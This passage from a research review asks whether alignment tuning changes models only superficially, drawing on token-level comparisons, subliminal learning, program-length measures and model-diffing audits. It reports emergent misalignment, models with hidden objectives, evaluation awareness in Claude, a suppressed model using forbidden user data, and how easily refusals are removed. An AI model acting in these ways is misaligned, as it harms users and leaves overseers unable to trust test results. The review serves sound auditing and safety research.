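Even if tuning had reversed the verdict on 1,000 questions like this one, the share of shifted positions would still be about 0.3%. And if the base model had ranked "Yes" second instead of fourth, no positions would count as shifted.

### How rare tokens compound

When an answer contains several shifts, their effects on its probability multiply. The probability that a model writes a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

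P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) · P(t₂ | request, t₁) · P(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) · …

Suppose that at 20 positions in a 300-token answer, the base model gives the tuned model's token a probability of 0.02. That is 6.7% of the positions, within the range that Lin and colleagues found. Under the base model, these positions multiply the answer's probability by 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴. If the tuned model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The tuned model is then about 10³³ times as likely to write this exact answer, even if the two models have identical probabilities everywhere else.

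The relevant measure is the ratio, because any particular long text is improbable. If each of the other 280 tokens has a probability of 0.9, either model has only about one chance in 10¹³ of writing all 280 exactly.

Even the ratio can exaggerate the change. A base model that opens with "These are" instead of "Here are" may go on to make the same points in other words. If all 20 shifts were like this, both models would be about equally likely to give the same advice, and only the exact wording would be improbable for the base model. So researchers can't tell whether the answer's content changed from the share of shifted tokens or the answer's probability. They have to replace some tokens and see what the model writes next.

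### Swapping tokens between two models

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this with models trained for mathematical reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training uses a program to check the final answer and makes solutions that reach the right answer more probable. One version used a training recipe called SimpleRL and the other a less restrictive one called DAPO.

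As in the earlier token comparisons, both models predicted each token of an answer that the trained model had written. Instead of base rank, Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ · (P + Q).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. It corrects the misleading result from base rank in both invented examples. The divergence is 0.26 for the question about two medicines, where base rank showed no shift, and about 0.001 for the question about saving water, where base rank showed a shift.

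On AIME 2024 competition problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where it exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. A cut-off at rank 3 would therefore have missed most of the positions where training had a clear effect.

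Meng and colleagues then let one model write an answer, but had the other choose the token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished the answer alone. The table shows how many swaps per answer it took to raise the base model to about the trained model's accuracy, or to lower the trained model to about the base model's. The counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

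| Problems and training | Tokens swapped in from | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
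| | Base model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained model | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| | Base model | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

In one case, changing 13 tokens per answer more than doubled the base model's accuracy. The base model wrote the rest of the solution, which supports the claim that the ability came from pre-training. The result also shows that changing under 2% of an answer can determine whether it is right.

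The swaps that ruined the trained model's answers are even more relevant to the token counts. Meng and colleagues report that the base model's tokens were mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often have considered them equivalent to the ones they replaced. Lin and colleagues judged shifts by the kinds of words involved, but if a harmless-looking substitution can make a solution wrong, a list of shifted words is a poor guide to how much the shifts matter.

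However, the right token depends on the problem and on what the model has written so far, and the experiment ran the trained model at every step to find it. The thirteen swaps show where in an answer the training takes effect, but they don't measure how much the model learned, because choosing them used all of the trained model's weights.

The results also cover only one kind of training. When Meng and colleagues gave the same base model supervised fine-tuning instead, the divergence was high at many more positions and throughout the answer. Alignment tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning, so its effects may be spread over more of an answer. The swaps changed success at mathematics, which is a skill, so they are only indirect evidence of what a few tokens could do to a model's attitudes.

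### Words that open a sentence

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* found a similar concentration with a different method. It compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with much smaller Qwen models and counted the positions where their top-ranked tokens differed. As the answer went on, the rate of disagreement between the reasoning model and the small models without reasoning training fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%, whereas it stays low between ordinary assistants and their base models.

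Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences. The disagreement rate fell from about 40% to 15% over the first few tokens of a sentence. Common words at these points were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively".

The difference in size could explain some of this, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model's predictions would often differ from a larger model's anyway. But a reasoning model of the same size matched the large model's predictions far more closely throughout, so reasoning training seems to matter more than size.

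The paper calls these words stylistic but still concludes that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. That conclusion makes sense because the words affect what the model writes next. A model is likely to check its last step after "Wait" and to build on it after "Therefore". In a further experiment, the large model began some or all of the sentences and a weaker model completed them. This kept 86–100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult problems and cut computation by 30–50%. However, the large model kept writing until the weaker model's predictions had matched its own several times in a row, so it wrote much more than the opening of some sentences.

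### A disposition carried by 2% of positions

The closest evidence on attitudes comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model made to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as the teacher and student shared a base model.

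Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to what they call divergence tokens, the rare tokens where teachers with different preferences would differ. Given a number sequence such as "142, 87, 305", a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would produce the same next token at most positions, but occasionally they would produce different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that most of the transfer disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of the student's training.

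That paper also points out that this research doesn't settle what a student learns from a teacher that loves owls. The student may have picked up an attitude, the teacher's preference for owls, or only the concept of an owl, which it then brings up more easily when someone asks for a favourite animal.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) helps separate the two. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3 32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. On a test in which a model manages an operation and must choose between its objective and people's safety, the first copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original. Both copies then served as teachers, answering thousands of ordinary questions, mostly about science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that all the teachers could get right, took one correct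 answer from each teacher, and used the answers to train three smaller students whose base models differed from the teachers'.

With these teachers, all three students moved towards their own teacher's disposition. Both dispositions involve the concept of harm, so a stronger concept of harm alone would not explain why the students moved in opposite directions. Transfer was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were Mistral models. Compliance with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so the students had learned a particular way of weighing goals against risk and had not become safer or less safe in general.

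Tang and Yen then looked for divergence tokens in the teachers' answers. These are tokens that the teacher writing the answer ranked as most likely at that position, while the other teacher ranked a different token as most likely. About 2% of positions qualified. They contained ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold", which qualified in only some of the places where they occurred. Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training for two students and compared the result with leaving out the same number of random positions. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the cautious teacher and students of the harm-accepting one.

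| Student | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Compared with removing tokens at random, removing the divergence tokens closed 28% of the gap for Qwen and 64% for Granite, without a significant loss of accuracy on new questions. The divergence tokens therefore accounted for far more of the disposition than their roughly 2% share of the text, but the rest came from the other 98%. Some of this remainder may come from positions where both teachers ranked the same token first but gave it different probabilities, which a comparison of top choices would miss.

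In this experiment, the two teachers' top choices on ordinary questions diverged in this way at about 2% of positions, compared with the 22% at which Llama-2's base and chat versions put different tokens first. Yet one teacher avoided harm more than twice as often as the other. Researchers who saw only the token comparison would have had little reason to expect this difference.

Such weak signals can add up over a large dataset. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals, in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's animal increased more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, this happened in 14 cases. At the smaller scale, a teacher that preferred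 tigers could produce a student that leaned towards lions.

### Measuring a change by the length of a program

Counting tokens is only one way to measure the size of a change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed to measure how much information it takes to get a given performance out of a model. Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs, such as school maths problems that score 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of T at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that achieves at least that score on average:

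C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves word problems without any help has to contain everything it needs, including a grasp of English and arithmetic, so this number is presumably very large. Conditional task complexity lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The amount of information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that reaches a given performance without the model and the shortest that does so with it. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks, a short program that can use a pre-trained model is enough to reach high performance.

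No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and some contained a small set of extra weights for the model. The researchers used the model itself to compress the text and did not count standard software libraries toward a program's length.

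The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The models' pre-training used terabytes of text.

This measure also affects how to interpret Chen and colleagues' experiment, which altered only the last step of a model. They treated maths gains that a new output head could not reproduce as evidence of deeper change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, while some other programs were short and did much better. A change can therefore need little information even if it has to reach the model's inner layers.

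They then compared base models with their post-trained versions. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on school maths, and one of 3.1 megabytes on a test of following instructions. For the base version of SmolLM3 3B, the maths score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved either model's scores. Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on maths, but its larger effect was to make strong performance possible with a much shorter program.

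The gigabyte figure is probably much too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so this program seems to contain a full retrained copy of the model. The compressed maths dataset is under 4 megabytes, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training would be more than a thousand times shorter. Part of the contrast with the post-trained models was also to be expected, because their developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

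### Does performance keep rising with more tuning?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that if tuning only taught a format, a few examples would be enough and more would add nothing. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples or more of mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that take several steps. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

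P ∝ D^(1/b).

Under such a law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, each doubling would multiply the score by about 1.15. This can't continue forever, since scores can't exceed 100%, but the curves had not flattened after 100 examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the school maths test, and the maths model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths model's only 0.24%. A judge that favours a chatty style over correctness will make stylistic tuning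 look more complete than it is, which weakens the kind of comparison that first supported the hypothesis.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis does not require performance to level off early. Their definition includes the target δ because a model can get most of the way on a task with little information, while the last few points may take any amount. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

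The two findings are compatible, but the reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial. Their method also gives only an upper limit on how much information a task needs. Finding a short program proves that the task needs little information, but failing to find one can't count against the hypothesis, because one may still exist.

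It is also unclear why the scores rise. Raghavendra and colleagues say that a model may be learning to reason better or learning to apply reasoning it already had. The second possibility would fit the claim that the ability came from pre-training. Either way, their results count against the idea that tuning changes only style, because wrong answers became right.

### How much information does it take to reverse a preference?

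Description length depends on how much information a change needs, regardless of what the change is about. A few hundred bits can be enough to reverse one of a model's opinions, whereas a program that teaches the model a large city's telephone directory would have to include megabytes of names and numbers and might leave its opinions unchanged.

For yes-or-no verdicts, this follows from the definition. Take the shortest program that makes a model answer moral questions as a thoughtful adviser would, and add one line of Python that exchanges the two verdicts:

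`answer = {"Yes":"No","No":"Yes"}[answer]`

The new program gives the opposite advice on every question. If T is the task of giving the adviser's verdicts and T′ the task of giving the opposite ones, then

C(T′_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + c,

where c is the length of the added line, here 40 characters or 320 bits. The same step works in the other direction, so the complexities of two opposite sets of verdicts can never differ by more than c. Prompts show the same symmetry. "Put people's safety before the goal" and "Put the goal before people's safety" consist of the same words and need about the same number of bits.

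Tang and Yen trained two opposed teacher models on the same 22 scenarios. Each scenario ended in a decision with a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding continuation, and the training differed only in which continuation it rewarded. Afterwards, the two models scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 74.2% for the original model. The training used little material and barely changed the models' ability, but they make opposite choices about risks to people in many of the test cases.

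A direction inside a model also takes little storage. In Gemma 2 2B it is 2,304 numbers, or 4.6 kilobytes at 16 bits each, compared with 151 kilobytes for school maths. Yet removing the refusal direction makes the tuned version comply with most harmful requests. Preferences may often be single directions too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work by Blank and colleagues in which adding a single vector closely reproduced the effect of a teacher's system prompt, and students acquired the teacher's trait by learning a similar vector.

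Program length may be more useful for measuring how hard a model's attitude is to change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to measure how easily people can access a published model's unsafe abilities. Researchers could also look for the shortest program that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and compare its length for the base and tuned versions. For the tuned Gemma, the shortest program is at most about 5 kilobytes, since that is enough to hold the refusal direction and a short script to remove it. This suggests that the refusals are easy to undo.

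Keeping a change small can make a hidden preference more likely to spread from one model to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model's bias typically did not transfer to a student model when training could alter all the student's weights freely. The bias often transferred strongly when they allowed only a low-rank update, which has far fewer adjustable numbers, or penalised large changes. They had expected such restrictions to protect the student. They suggest that the restrictions favour simple changes, and that a hidden preference may be one of the simplest changes that fit the data.

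## Can a model's attitudes change without showing in ordinary answers?

Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 1,000 requests, which is too few to reliably detect an attitude that rarely affects answers. Suppose training has taught a model to side with the employer whenever someone asks for help forming a trade union, and one request in 10,000 asks for this. The chance that a random set of 1,000 requests contains no such request is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Researchers would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single unusual answer would barely change the averages.

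Researchers could ask the model about unions if they knew to look there, but often they don't know what to look for. Activations may help them find the change because the same weights process every text. Training on union disputes could change the model's activations while it writes a recipe, even if the recipe stays the same. A model can also represent something that affects its answer but doesn't appear in it, for example that the conversation looks like a test.

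### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 models with known peculiarities. Researchers had made them by narrowly fine-tuning seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that a cake should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six to hint at a secret word without saying it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

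They compared each model with its version before the narrow fine-tuning, which I will call the original model, on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

δ̄_j = the average over all texts x of [ h_j^after(x) − h_j^before(x) ].

Averaging removes changes that depend on the text. If the activation moves from (2, 1) to (2.5, 3) on one text and from (0, 4) to (−0.5, 6) on another, the average difference is (0, 2), which is the shift the two texts share.

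To interpret this vector, they inserted a scaled copy of it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model favoured. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned "a cozy cat coffee".

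Minder and colleagues then gave these words and steered answers to an automated investigator built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a few questions. A second investigator could only chat with the models. Another language model graded the conclusions from 1 to 5, with 2 for identifying the broad subject and 4 or more for identifying specific details.

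| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator with the activation differences did far better, but a grade of 2 is little evidence about attitudes. For the bad-advice models, naming medicine as the subject was enough to earn that grade, and training on good medical advice might leave a similar list of words. Without asking any questions, the investigator reliably noticed bad training data or strange behaviour in only three of those six models.

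The trace also seems to be a side effect of how researchers make these models. The training texts all share a subject, so a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by resetting only the δ̄ component of the activations to its original value. All three then predicted their training texts less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

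Mixing pre-training text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten training texts weakened it a lot, and with equal amounts no investigator averaged above a 2. The planted false beliefs also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep much of a planted belief after most of the trace has gone.

Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary assistants. A trace found by their method is good evidence of a change, but failing to find one would be very weak evidence that an assistant's attitudes had stayed the same.

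### Delta-Crosscoder

Because crosscoders favour shared latents, they can also miss a narrow change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a term to the training objective:

L_Δ = ‖ (h_after − h_before) − (W_after − W_before) z_Δ ‖².

Here z_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved latents, and the two W matrices hold their vectors in each model. The term rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference itself, even when it is small compared with the activations. They also train the dictionary on both models' answers to the same prompts, where the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to find.

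Using this method, the researchers found latents that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models they tested. An older design with designated shared latents worked for six models, and BatchTopK worked for four or five (the paper gives both figures). The latents also affected whether a model endorsed specific claims. For example, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when the researchers added the cake latent's vector.

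To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and no latent stood out as belonging to one copy. This is reassuring, but an auditor normally compares models that do differ, mostly in harmless ways. The paper also claims 0% false positives, but it uses the term for models in which the method found no working latent. Of the top three latents they examined in each model, usually only the first had a systematic effect on behaviour, so many of the others were false positives in the usual sense.

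### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

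To find the cause, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the narrow fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their activity rose, and steered with the top 1,000. The ten with the strongest effect included several for sarcasm. The strongest activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its vector to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

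This latent became more active before the answers changed. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but none of the test answers counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

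These are the clearest cases of an internal change that standard test answers did not reveal. However, Wang and colleagues first identified the latent using openly malicious models. When they later ranked latents using only the training texts, not the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An investigator who did not know about the misalignment would have had to pick those four out of the list and recognise what they meant.

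The results support the claim that the representation comes from pre-training. The latent responds strongly to characters in pre-training text, and its vector worked in GPT-4o before the narrow fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than an example answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens something the model already has.

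GPT-4o had already gone through alignment tuning, though, so steering it cannot show that the base model had the same latent. Safety training does not seem necessary for the effect, since a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a persona direction before training any misaligned model, then intervened on it and used matched random directions as controls. This is better evidence that the direction is a cause, because it was not chosen by looking at the result.

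The same results are evidence against the claim that fine-tuning changes only style. Models trained on bad code or bad advice about cars began to recommend crimes. Sarcastic recommendations could be considered only a change in style, but sarcasm does not explain the effect. Some of the models trained on obviously wrong advice did give absurd or satirical answers, but the main test did not count those as misaligned. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less satirical and scored slightly higher for misalignment.

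It is less clear whether the attitude that changed belonged to the network itself or to a character it plays. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misaligned answers. Both results fit the view that fine-tuning changed which character the model plays by default, rather than giving the network a lasting aim of its own.

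### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic has used model diffing on models it was about to release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, compares an early snapshot from tuning with the final model. The researchers trained a dictionary on a snapshot from the same stage and measured which latents rose most on different kinds of text, including invented scenarios meant to elicit wrongdoing such as blackmail.

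| Texts | Some of the ten latents that rose most (rank) |
|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Fake or suspicious content (1), machine-generated text (9) |
| Blackmail scenarios | Machine-generated text (1), rationalism and AI safety (2), fictional content (7) |
| Tests for flattery | Explanatory technical language (1), encyclopedic content (4) |
| Random chat questions | The start of a user's question (1), the colon after the user's label (2) |

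Activations on random chat questions suggest that the later part of tuning mostly taught Claude about the format of a conversation, while activations on the scenarios suggest that it made Claude more sensitive to signs that a situation is not real. Everyday questions would have missed this second change, so the choice of text matters for activations too. For the invented temptations, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, before Claude had written anything, so the increase in activity cannot simply reflect Claude's own remarks about being tested.

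Anthropic then suppressed these and other related vectors to see whether they affect behaviour. In one scenario, Claude had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use", which it normally left alone. With the latent for fake content suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. Suppression generally made Claude more willing to go along with harmful requests, but it still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

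These effects pass the intervention test, but the latents explain little of the normal variation in behaviour. Anthropic ran an earlier snapshot ten times on each of 100 scenarios. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four main latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had risen, but it noted that this does not rule out deception. It suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. That would still be a problem for evaluators, because the model might behave worse in situations it takes to be real.

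Later system cards report less definite results. Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that a latent for storytelling prose became more active on scenarios about sabotage, crime and blackmail, while several latents for harmful content became less active. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as low-stakes fiction, but Anthropic says the significance of these changes is unclear. A separate check during reinforcement learning found no substantial increase in the activity of latents for evaluation awareness or deception.

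In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. That result alone does not show which stage of training produced the ability. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again analyses the model's internals and includes a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions".

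### A topic is not an attitude

Much of this evidence depends on how people label latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers sorted by hand the 200 latents that changed most in each direction after harmful fine-tuning. Most had nothing obvious to do with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or single tokens. But latents for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play rose in every model, and those for refusal and empathy fell. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern repeated across models, but the researchers still had to choose which of the many changes to test.

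In Claude's case, an automated system labelled most of the latents, but people labelled those about fake content, machine-generated text and fiction. The latent for "fake or suspicious content" responds to false statements and made-up terms. An invented scenario contains many of both, so the latent may represent a feature of the text rather than a belief that someone is testing the model. Anthropic partly addressed this by suppressing 14 vectors from several sources, including one derived from the difference between a prompt that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation. The strength of the suppression's effect varied with the vector and the scenario.

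Even a correct label for a latent may name only a topic rather than a preference. Kassem and colleagues found a latent in the cat-loving model that responds most to cats and to number sequences like those in its training. When they added the latent's vector to the original model, that model talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. When they subtracted it from the cat-loving model and asked about its favourite animal, the model answered that it had none. The latent seems to contribute to the preference without containing all of it.

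Pairs of models with opposite attitudes to the same subject, like Tang and Yen's two teachers, would provide a better control. A latent that rises equally in both models probably tracks the subject, while a latent that rises in one model and falls in the other is much more likely to track an attitude. The investigators should also label the latents without knowing which model is which, because people who expect hostility can easily find it in a list of examples.

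### Finding a hidden objective in the outputs

Researchers may not need activations to find hidden changes, because the original token comparison ignored most of the output distribution. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in unrelated text from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word is still too improbable to appear in an answer, and it adds only about 0.00002 to the KL divergence. But its log-probability has risen by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. If the same word rises across thousands of unrelated texts, the pattern is clear.

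Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such patterns by comparing the score of every token v before and after fine-tuning:

Δ_v(x) = score_after(v | x) − score_before(v | x).

With their suggested settings, they do this for the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, keep the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in these lists. The method requires the models' scores but not their activations. It found more relevant tokens than the activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues at every mixture of training and web text they tried, including one with twice as much web text as training text. An automated investigator also did better with these tokens.

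They then tried the method on a model with a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A model that holds this belief and aims for high scores will add chocolate to some recipes where it doesn't belong, but its answers about tax law may be normal. Further training taught the model to hide its beliefs. Teams of auditors then tried to find the objective, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

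Kocher and colleagues used an open copy of this experiment, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One pass over unrelated text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". Forms of "AI" topped the list, which fits the common theme. The choice of text again affected the results, as Spanish text brought up names of colours, which are part of a belief about answers in Spanish.

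This is a strong result for a method that looks only at outputs, but matching tokens to beliefs is easier when you already have the list of beliefs. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" are specific, but "math" and "Tech" could come from many kinds of training. Counting how many of the 52 beliefs match the tokens from a harmlessly tuned model would show how much of the result is coincidence. Like latents, the tokens can reveal a belief's topic without revealing what the model believes about it. A model that believes reward models love chocolate and one that believes they hate it would probably both give "chocolate" a higher score, so an auditor would still have to ask for recipes to tell them apart.

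Another output-based method makes such behaviour appear more often. Aranguri and McGrath introduced logit diff amplification in 2025, which exaggerates the difference between two models while they write:

amplified score = score_new + α · (score_new − score_old).

With α = 0 this gives the new model, and with α = −1 the old one. It multiplies each token's probability in the new model by (P_new / P_old)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a threatening opening has a probability of 0.1% in the old model and 1% in the new one. With α = 1 it rises to about 9%, and with α = 2 to about 51%, so researchers would need a handful of samples instead of hundreds to see it.

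Anthropic applied this amplification method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model. Amplification made the model write more often, and earlier in its answers, that a scenario looked like a test. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed a plan to split up its own monitoring system without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. The output probabilities contained signs of evaluation awareness that the ordinary answer did not show. This agrees with the evidence from the latents and doesn't depend on how they were labelled.

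Amplification can also turn a harmless change into a fault. Anthropic's amplified model became blunt with users who got their facts wrong, probably because training had made Claude less flattering. A high α can make the text incoherent before a rare behaviour appears. The same α can also produce different amounts of change in different pairs of models, so *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends measuring the change by KL divergence instead. In tests with six fine-tuned versions of one model, plotting how often a given failure occurred against KL divergence gave roughly the same curve for each version. An auditor who finds a behaviour by amplification can then test the unamplified model on the kind of request where it appeared.
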